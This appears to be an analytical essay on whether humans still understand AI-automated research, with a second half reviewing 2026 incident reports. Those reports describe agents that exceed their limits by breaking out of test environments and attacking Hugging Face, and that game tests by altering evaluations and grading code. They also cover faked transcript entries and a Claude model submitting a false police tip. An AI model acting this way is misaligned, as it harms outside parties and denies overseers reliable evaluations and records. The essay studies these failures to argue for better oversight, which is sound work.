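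It can be hard to tell whether a company has crossed a red line. Anthropic wrote a fairly specific threshold for itself, and well-informed people still disagreed about whether the company had crossed it months earlier. A regulator could instead require a company to act once a crossing is plausible, or tie the limit to something easier to measure, such as the time between one model and the next. But a limit that is easy to measure may be only loosely related to the danger, and a company could stay within it while progress sped up in other ways.

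## Whether people still read and understand the changes

None of the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish about the pace of their research shows whether their staff understand the changes they approve. The closest figure is how often people step in to correct an agent, but they may do that only because its program crashed. Staff understand a change only if someone responsible for it can explain it without help from an AI.

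Programmers have traditionally gained this understanding through code review, where they comment on each other's proposed changes. Companies keep their reviews private, but open-source projects review code in public, so outsiders can count the comments.

### Comments on open-source AI code

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined the public AI projects of 224 organisations. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were widely used, with October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged changes. They classed a change as AI-assisted if a coding agent had left some trace in it, such as an automatic signature. By the end, about 17% of changes had such a trace. This is a minimum, because many tools leave none.

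The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in spring 2026 than in early 2024, and reviewers' comments did not keep up. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the early-2024 rate for ordinary changes and 36% for AI-assisted ones. (The study found no AI-assisted changes in early 2024, so both percentages use the same starting rate.)

The table lists the length of the changes separately from the number of comments on each. It covers only changes that a person reviewed, and it excludes accounts that submit very large numbers of changes.

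| | Lines per change | Comments per change | Comments per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 366 | 1.45 | 3.96 |
| April to June 2026, ordinary | 597 | 1.13 | 1.89 |
| April to June 2026, AI-assisted | 758 | 1.18 | 1.55 |

Reviewers left about a fifth fewer comments on each ordinary change, but the changes were 63% longer, and the extra length accounts for most of the fall. AI-assisted changes received slightly more comments than ordinary ones, so reviewers don't seem to be neglecting AI-written code in particular. They comment on each change nearly as much as before, but each change now contains a lot more code.

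Comment rates are decent evidence that reviewers are giving each change less attention, but weak evidence of how much they understand. A comment shows that somebody read at least part of a change. When there is no comment, the reviewer may have understood the code perfectly and had nothing to add, or an automated reviewer may already have caught the small faults. Even outside the high-volume accounts, only 20% to 26% of changes in this study had any comments on particular lines. Some of the extra length is also harmless, because the line counts include software-generated files that nobody would normally read.

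A simpler measure is the share of changes that anyone reviewed at all. For ordinary changes, this share stayed near 80% throughout. It was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes, but this gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of contributors. The exception is 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and only 20% in June 2026. Among projects that were active in every quarter, the share fell much less, to about 40%, so a good part of the drop comes from projects that joined the sample later. Bodkin and colleagues identified the accounts by volume alone and do not know how much of the accounts' work an AI did.

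These accounts matter more now because their share of merged changes rose from 5% to 15%. Across all the changes in the study, the share that a second person reviewed fell from 76% to 69%. That decline is moderate, but AI use is visible in only about a sixth of these projects' changes. The decline could be much larger at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, or the company's reviewers could be more disciplined than open-source volunteers, but nobody outside the company has the data to tell.

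### Losing the skill to supervise

A reviewer with plenty of time still needs to know enough to recognise a fault. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how AI assistance affects this knowledge in a randomised experiment. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on the library without AI.

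The programmers with AI scored 17 percentage points lower (an average of 50% against 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works). They were not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the chatbot. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. Finding errors is the skill that a reviewer of AI-written code needs most.

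Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the chatbot. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39%. Two who also had it write the code, but then asked it questions until they understood the result, averaged 86%. These groups are too small to prove anything, and participants chose their own way of working, so the two may have been better or more curious programmers. Other trials had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one with 211 participants in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, mostly among people who asked for explanations. In a larger set of trials, with 1,222 participants, assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

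All of this concerns people learning something new over an hour or so. Senior researchers at AI companies already have the skill, but they risk losing it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this risk in 1983 in "Ironies of Automation", a paper about the people who supervise automated industrial processes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) restates her argument that the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness of the situation decline. The operator is then least prepared when the system fails and somebody has to take over.

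The decline happens because ordinary work is also practice. An engineer who fixes a crashed training run every week learns what a healthy run looks like. If an agent fixes 50 of the year's 52 crashes, the engineer sees only the two it couldn't fix, which are likely to be the hardest, and has had almost no practice on the easy ones. The knowledge of an engineer who stops working on AI training code also goes out of date quickly, a problem that Bainbridge's operators largely didn't have. The code changes every day, whereas a chemical plant stays much the same for years, so an operator's old knowledge remains roughly correct.

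Mitchell and colleagues collect evidence that something similar is happening to people who supervise coding agents. Experienced developers tend to trust that an agent will do what its plan says, and to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. When an agent repeatedly asks people for permission, they stop paying attention to what they are approving. AI developers also often use people's approvals to train later models, so approving work without reading it could teach the next model that the work was good.

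### The least a supervisor has to understand

Nobody supervising thousands of agents could know everything they do, so a useful standard has to require less. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose one called the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. For a given job, it is the minimum a person must understand about a task to oversee an AI that performs it.

A person above the threshold has three abilities. They can check more than whether an output looks plausible, for example by finding a step that the evidence does not support. They can rebuild the reasoning behind the output under time pressure when something goes wrong. And they can tell when the work should stop because evidence is missing or the risk is too high. According to Lin and colleagues, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another. A software engineer does not need to remember a programming language's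 exact syntax, but must know what the program assumes and how it can fail.

They also argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly instead of declining along with understanding. While the AI works well, a person who understands the task and one who doesn't both approve good work, and nobody can tell them apart. The difference appears only when something unusual happens and one of them can't diagnose it. Lin and colleagues call approving work without understanding the task "empty oversight". A more reliable AI could therefore make matters worse in one respect, because fewer failures give people fewer chances to discover that nobody understands the system.

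This account persuasively explains why the loss would be hard to see, but Lin and colleagues have not measured where the threshold lies or shown that it is sharp. A team's understanding might fade so unevenly that some members could still handle most surprises. But the practical advice from Lin and colleagues doesn't depend on a sharp threshold. They recommend that organisations regularly test people without AI assistance, for instance by planting a fault in a program and asking the engineer responsible to find it. If people keep failing, the organisation should redesign the work, give them a narrower role, or hand responsibility to someone who can meet it.

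### What staff say about their own work

Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who writes that his colleagues are losing both the ability and the will to take real ownership of research that models carry out. "I myself barely look at raw code anymore," he adds. They also quote "roon", a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, who says that people at OpenAI have no real choice but to ask one copy of the Astra model to read what another has produced. He thinks people were still reading the code as recently as one or one and a half model generations earlier.

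One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another told the company about days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, which would limit the pace as Amdahl's law describes. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, reports in *Automating AI Research* that the vast majority of people he meets at the leading companies and around Silicon Valley now code entirely through AI, and that they increasingly have AI write the tests and check the code too.

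All of this evidence is testimony, and none of it measures the share of changes that nobody has read. Selsam was writing to warn the public about AI, and Anthropic chose which employees to quote. People who post about their work online may also use AI more heavily than their colleagues. But these are insiders describing their own habits, and it is unflattering to admit to no longer reading the code. Their statements are good evidence that some capable researchers at OpenAI have largely stopped reading code, but we can't reliably infer from them how common this is there or at Anthropic.

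People can also understand the work without reading the code. The head of a large engineering team may read no code and still be able to explain how the system fits together, which parts are fragile and why the team chose one design over another. Someone would have to ask Selsam's colleagues to explain these things to find out whether they still can.

### Examining people on their own work

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of research much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. If nobody could explain the work, the company would have to stop using it.

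The auditors, ideally outsiders who have worked inside the company for some months, first select contributions to study. A contribution could be a change to a training recipe, a new dataset or a finished experiment, however many agents and code edits went into it. The auditors choose some at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team whose output has tripled while reviewers are leaving fewer comments. They then study the code, results and decision records without telling the team.

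The team learns of the audit only when the auditors are ready to schedule a meeting, and the meeting must take place before anyone could learn the work from scratch. It lasts up to about 90 minutes. Team members may use software to find and display their work, but they must answer the questions themselves, immediately and without AI. They explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what happened in the experiments. No single person has to know everything, but someone on the team must be able to answer each important question.

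This fits the idea of collective understanding in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), where members of a group know different things and can find and combine what the others know. A document that contains the answer doesn't count as understanding unless someone can use it.

The auditors then grade the team. They require thorough knowledge of the design, the code and the process, and good familiarity with the results. They do not require the team to explain a trained model's behavior beyond what anyone in the field could. A team that passes may still get advice, and one that passes conditionally must close smaller gaps by a deadline. If the team fails, the company must stop developing the contribution and withhold anything that depends on it, including from internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team understands it. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release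 anything and must withdraw earlier releases.

In one of their invented examples, which Claude drafted and they edited, an audit finds a problem that ordinary checks missed. A team of five has a program that tries out many training settings, scores the resulting models and automatically passes the best one to other teams. Agents wrote about 70% of the program, and every change passed its tests and had a human reviewer. The team leader explains the design well and says the program leaves runs that stop early out of the ranking. The auditor asks to see where it does this, but the program actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the other runs, so a run that never finished could win. Nobody on the team knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit.

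In another example, the team passes the audit even though an engineer threw out a strange test result for a poor reason. The engineer knows what was done and, when questioned, can see the reason was poor. Bodkin and colleagues treat this as bad scientific judgement, which calls for advice, rather than a lack of understanding. Separating the two gives a cleaner measure of understanding, but a team can then pass and still be wrong.

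### How many audits it takes

Suppose a share *f* of a company's contributions would fail an audit. If the auditors pick one at random, the chance that it passes is 1 − *f*. The chance that *n* independent audits all pass is (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this equal to the desired chance of detection, *D*, and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln(1 − *D*) / ln(1 − *f*)

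If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, the company needs 17 audits for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, because ln(0.01) / ln(0.75) is just over 16.

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Because the formula does not include the number of contributions, seventeen audits work as well for a company that makes 50,000 contributions a quarter as for one that makes 500. Auditing is therefore one of the few forms of human oversight that do not need more people as agents do more work. However, a faster company would need to audit more often, because a team could stop understanding its work early in a quarter and build a great deal on it before the next audits.

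But the formula gives the chance of discovering that failures are common, which is much easier than finding a particular failure. If a company makes 5,000 contributions and one of them is dangerous, 17 random audits have about a 0.3% chance of including it. Passing 17 audits in a row also doesn't prove much, because if 5% of contributions would fail, there is still a 42% chance that 17 audits find nothing. The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure they meet. If they recognise only half, the company needs 35 audits instead of 17.

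### Objections to the audits

Teams could cram for the audit, though the short notice makes this harder, and an auditor who keeps asking follow-up questions, as in the example of the unfinished runs, can often tell a rehearsed answer from real knowledge. Telling people not to use AI would not be enough to enforce a ban. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, though they were working alone online, and a ban is easier to enforce in a face-to-face meeting. Successful cramming would also do some good, since somebody would then understand the contribution, but it would hide the fact that the company had been using the contribution when nobody understood it.

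A failed audit could also make an engineer the scapegoat for a pace that management set. Bodkin and colleagues answer that teams are responsible collectively, that a failure should never affect anyone's performance review, and that the penalties fall on the organisation. This is right in principle but hard to guarantee, because if an audit holds up a major release, everyone at the company will know which team failed it.

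Competition is a more serious threat, because a company losing ground to a rival has a strong incentive to choose more lenient auditors or a lower standard. The proposed remedy is to make auditors independent, preferably under a law that binds all the leading companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither has promised to let them test what staff understand. Without a legal requirement, companies would probably keep the audits only while they rarely stopped anything important.

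Nobody has tried these audits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot with 22 of them, enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if a tenth of contributions would fail. Two auditors would grade each audit separately, to see whether they agree. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the time to bring the auditors in. A company with a research budget in the billions could easily afford this. But if the pilot found no gaps, no one could tell whether the staff understood their work or the auditors had asked the wrong questions. The company could help settle this by planting a few contributions that a team had been told not to study, at some further cost.

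### AI reviewers as a substitute

Perhaps people no longer need to understand the changes, because AI systems can check them better. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai and found that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of them before they caused harm. Engineers whom Anthropic considers among the best in the world had written that code, and the company's usual checks had missed the bugs.

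This shows that AI review adds something to human review, but not that it can replace it. The sample includes only bugs that the existing checks missed, and nobody reports how many bugs Claude would have missed among those that people caught. Claude also missed about two thirds of the bugs behind the incidents, so on this evidence it is best to use both.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people cannot approve every action an agent takes, and recommends that they decide at set points, chosen according to how risky and how reversible the action is. Between those points, AI can help with the checking, and people can review work in batches. If agents prove reliable, the organisation can require fewer approvals. This is sensible for most companies that use agents, but riskier for a company that uses them to build new models, because the agents'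 record of reliability comes from being observed. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, Selsam argues that models have become so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to learn how they behave when they think nobody is watching. If he is right, a long record of good behaviour under observation is a poor reason to reduce oversight.

Small errors could also build up over many generations of models. Clark gives the example of an alignment technique that is 99.9% accurate. If each generation depends on the one before and nobody corrects the errors, accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations (0.999^50) and about 61% after 500. Real errors would not multiply this regularly, and an AI reviewer might correct some of them, unless it had inherited the same errors from those earlier models.

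Bodkin and colleagues conclude that AI review cannot replace human understanding until somebody can make a strong case that it is safe. That seems right for now, but it may change. In principle, a trustworthy AI could tell developers what changed, why and with what effect, even if none of them could have worked it out. But the people who judge whether it is trustworthy need some understanding of their own, or they can only check its answers against other AI systems.

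AI could also help people understand the changes. The two programmers who had the chatbot write their code and then asked it questions scored above the quiz average of those who had no AI. A company could ask its engineers to do the same with each important change, and then test them without the AI. This would take up some of the time the agents saved.

### A choice that can hide an error

The decline in understanding is mostly a choice. Anthropic has warned publicly that people may not be able to review code as fast as Claude writes it, and two OpenAI researchers have said that they or their colleagues now read little of the code. Managers who know this and continue are accepting a risk, wisely or not. It is usually unfair to call the engineers careless. Lin and colleagues point out that people who approve work without much thought are responding rationally to an organisation that rewards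 speed. An engineer who insisted on understanding every change would finish far less than their colleagues, and might well have to explain why.

Loss of oversight becomes an error when a company believes that its people understand the changes better than they do. This mistake is easy to make because an approval looks the same whether or not the reviewer understood the change. Managers of the open-source projects could have seen the review rate stay near 80% for two years and concluded that nothing had changed, even though the amount of comment on each line fell by half. In the example of the unfinished runs, the team leader thought he knew how his program worked and was not hiding anything from the auditor.

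## What incident reports show about error and delay

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. About 1,200 agents were exchanging messages, although staff believed that each was working alone in a sealed environment. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI found out a week after the attack had ended. Several reported incidents show how developers lost track of what their own systems were doing, and for how long, though no reported incident has involved an AI building its successor from start to finish.

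### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to use that weakness to obtain hidden data. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It had blocked the agents' direct internet access and given them an internal store from which they could install software.

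Some of the tasks were probably unintentionally impossible. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that could not do a task as set looked for other ways to pass, and some noticed that they could leave messages for one another in the shared store.

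Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and counted more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task. They held back because they expected a second check on how they had obtained it. OpenAI was not running such a check, but the agents spent much of their later effort looking for a way to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scoring.

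The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. More than 90% of the 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began soon joined in. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data had been affected.

### Early signals

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this as it developed.

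| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet | OpenAI's account describes no response |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to a test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the store | They took the store offline that day, rebuilt it, and resumed testing on 7 July |
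| 19 July | An alert showed unusual account activity | They began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

The response on 5 July was quick, but it addressed only the weakness the agents had used, not their behaviour. Agents got back on the internet early on 8 July through a different, previously unknown weakness. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incidents had not understood that the message board existed or why it mattered. The on-call staff knew about the board on 27 June but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

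OpenAI took ten weeks from the first message, on 12 May, to understand what its agents were capable of doing together, and for most of that time somebody at the company had seen the evidence. In fairness to the company, agents had been cheating on tests for years, usually harmlessly, and a group of agents had never attacked another company before.

### Tests that the agents could change

On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control. OpenAI had not yet noticed the earlier attack and so had not removed this material, which made the next attack easier. The new agents obtained a large number of internal credentials, including some for OpenAI's own security-monitoring tool. In a test on the same day, an agent took over parts of the running evaluation, including connections that other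 agents were using.

In a later account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), OpenAI says that five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on its research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

This did less damage to outsiders than the attack on Hugging Face, but it bears more directly on self-improvement, because evaluations decide which changes a company keeps. Suppose a company is choosing between two training recipes. Models trained with recipe A solve 60 tasks out of 100. Models trained with recipe B solve 55, but they also alter the test and gain credit for ten tasks they did not solve. The company sees scores of 60 for A and 65 for B, so it chooses B. Its records of the scores and the choice will be accurate, but it will believe that B solves five more tasks than A when B actually solves five fewer. If the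 next round of research starts from B, people may also look for the cause of later problems in the wrong place.

Companies also use evaluations to judge how fast capability is growing and whether a model is safe to use, so an agent that can change the tests can affect what developers know about both. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine did this on a small scale when it defeated its honesty check, but its developers had only two code changes to read.

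Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that an altered test influenced a training decision. The agents were trying to pass a cybersecurity exercise, and one solved it as intended three minutes before staff began shutting the tests down. The independent evidence is also weakest for this incident, because METR's agreement with OpenAI covered events only up to 13 July. What outsiders know about the 19th comes from OpenAI.

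### What training had rewarded

After the attack, OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from the training runs behind the research model that did most of the attacking. It found that cheating and probing of the surrounding computer systems had both become more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data they were not meant to share, had risen sharply.

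In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original and copied it. The scoring software counted this as a success, so training made the behaviour more likely. As with Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning, the training process worked as built but taught something nobody wanted.

This part of the episode comes closest to opaque development as defined at the start. OpenAI did not know how its training was changing the model, and found out too late to prevent the attack. It had records of the models openly describing their cheating in their reasoning, but it had been monitoring reasoning mainly where staff used coding agents, and much less in research runs.

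The agents' own behaviour had also become part of the training. The research model was learning during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet through the store, and OpenAI thinks this kind of experience made agents more likely to think of a message board later. Nobody planned for one group of agents to influence the next in this way. METR could not investigate whether the research model would have contributed to commercial models, for example by writing their training data.

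OpenAI's records of which models came from which were good enough to act on. By 23 July it had reportedly stopped all work with that family of models, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the models derived from the one responsible. But on 29 July it found one more saved version still in light use and shut it down.

### The false police tip

Anthropic's cases were mostly less dramatic, and people took longer to notice them. In July 2026, the company had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its commercial models, make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred Claude from logging in, creating an account, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

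On 18 July, Claude reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it.

Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October, as CBS News reports. It had taken 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay unacceptable. The police had their own record of the tip in the website's files, but Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found it only after Anthropic told them. Both organisations had kept an accurate record for more than ten weeks before anyone read it.

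The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. In others, Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, or evaded limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as "persistence", meaning Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

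The company judges that the real-world impact was minimal. That may well be right, but outsiders can't easily check because the company withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

### Where error came in

Anthropic had already reported four more serious incidents, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The incidents started with this error, and without it Claude would have been attacking a simulation, as intended.

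| Episode | Part that human error played | Time before the developer knew |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Impossible tasks helped to start it, and misjudged signals prolonged it | 9 days from the start of the attack, 10 weeks from the first message |
| OpenAI's evaluations, 19 July | Undetected remains of the earlier attack made it easier | Under a day |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | A misconfigured connection started it | About 7 months for the earliest case |
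| False police tip | Incomplete instructions failed to prevent it | 72 days |

Errors contributed to every incident in the table, but they explain the delays better than the behaviour. The missing rule about forms did not lead Claude to invent a witness. A temporary worker with the same instructions would have understood that they should not use a murder inquiry to practise filling in forms. Likewise, an impossible task gives an agent a reason to look for another route, but most people stuck on a test do not break into another company to find out how the examiners mark it.

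The UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access deliberately switched on, which was the institute's normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The connection was not misconfigured, though the institute may have been wrong to think the arrangement safe. It has since stopped enabling internet access as standard.

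OpenAI's account also makes some of the errors look routine. OpenAI says that faults in its computer systems, subtle misconfigurations and the scale of its training make it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. A company that expects such errors, and trains agents that rarely give up, should expect some agents to exceed their limits. Perrow would probably have called the July attack a normal accident, since it needed impossible tasks, a shared store, unknown flaws and persistent agents all at once. OpenAI similarly blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". But the agents had got onto the internet in May, June and July, which is hard to reconcile with "rare".

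### Records afterwards and alerts in time

METR reconstructed the July attack from about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, using roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing that OpenAI provided free. The researchers could read only a small part themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the researchers missed for some time, and tended to describe the attackers' behaviour too charitably. METR saw no sign that the agents lied, but is not confident that it would have noticed.

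According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face first tried to use Anthropic's models against the attack. The models refused much of the work because of their safety rules, so the team switched to a Chinese open model.

The record was mostly sound. METR estimates that it had records of a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. All the examples METR found were small, obvious experiments meant to fool the automatic scorer, not people. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors, but METR says that the agents altered outputs in the transcripts it received. The two statements may refer to different logs, but neither document explains the difference.

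Even with all this material, METR could not establish why a large share of the agents, including every main organiser it had identified, suddenly stopped early on 12 July. Their stopping was a major reason the attack faded. The case therefore gives fairly good support to the claim that records allow people to reconstruct events afterwards, although the reconstruction had some gaps and took considerable resources.

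A search of old records can also miss incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four cybersecurity incidents. It found the fourth, from January, only after coming across more transcripts in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. At one minute each, reviewing those would have taken a person about 77 years of full-time work.

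This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. It probably catches more than half of such incidents, because a search that caught only half would have about a 6% chance of finding all four. But it could still be missing one in five, since a search that caught 80% would have a 41% chance of finding all four.

The claim that records do not give timely knowledge is harder to test. Most of these cases support it, but the alert on 19 July is a partial exception. It came at 12:03 UTC, nearly five hours before an agent took over part of the running evaluation, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. The alert came early enough, but staff responded too late. It was not clear at first what the alert was about, and it arrived at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco. OpenAI does not say whether the timing slowed the response.

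OpenAI later tested its newer system for monitoring written reasoning against the July events and reports that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its methods knowing what had happened, and a monitor usually does better on an attack its designers have already studied. The system also depends on agents writing down what they are doing. The models in this incident did so very openly, whereas GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information.

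These are only the incidents that somebody found. Hugging Face noticed the July attack because it was the victim, and its published account helped OpenAI recognise its own agents. A quietly altered evaluation or training recipe has no outside victim to report it. The companies also write much of the record. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR admits it weighed the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators, though it stands by its conclusions.

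### Responses and California's lawsuit

OpenAI has restricted its research systems' connections to the outside world. It is also adding independent barriers and extending its monitoring of written reasoning to training and evaluation runs. Staff are on call at all hours for the most severe alerts and are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If staff had applied that rule to the alert of 19 July, the tests would have stopped about four hours before the agents took over the evaluation.

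The rule will take a lot of staff time if there are many false alarms. If 30,000 agents are running and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand each day, staff must rule out 30 false alarms a day, which takes up to 15 hours of work. Staff will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive or to dismiss alerts more quickly.

Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing its training to make the behaviour less likely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This doesn't require anyone to read a log in time, but it covers only behaviour that Anthropic has thought to look for. Hugging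 Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Outsiders want more information about such incidents than the companies have volunteered. The Decoder reports that METR has called for developers to log them systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic for its rules on when staff must report incidents to the company's leaders, the people affected and the government.

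California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* that the state considers the attack on Hugging Face a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. When testing resumed on 7 July, OpenAI could have foreseen that agents would try to get out again, because its staff had seen agents use a message board and reach the internet in May, and had found them in administrator control of an internal system on 5 July. OpenAI could not have known about the flaws that let the agents out, because the company that makes the store's software did not know about them either, and nobody could have said whom the agents would attack.

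The answer also affects how to classify the failure. If OpenAI foresaw the danger and went ahead, it accepted a risk. If it should have foreseen the danger but did not, it made an error. If no competent developer could have foreseen it, the attack was closer to a default outcome of testing such agents in the usual way. OpenAI's timeline gives some support to the second reading, because there was little overlap between the people who had seen the message board and the people who could have stopped the tests over it.
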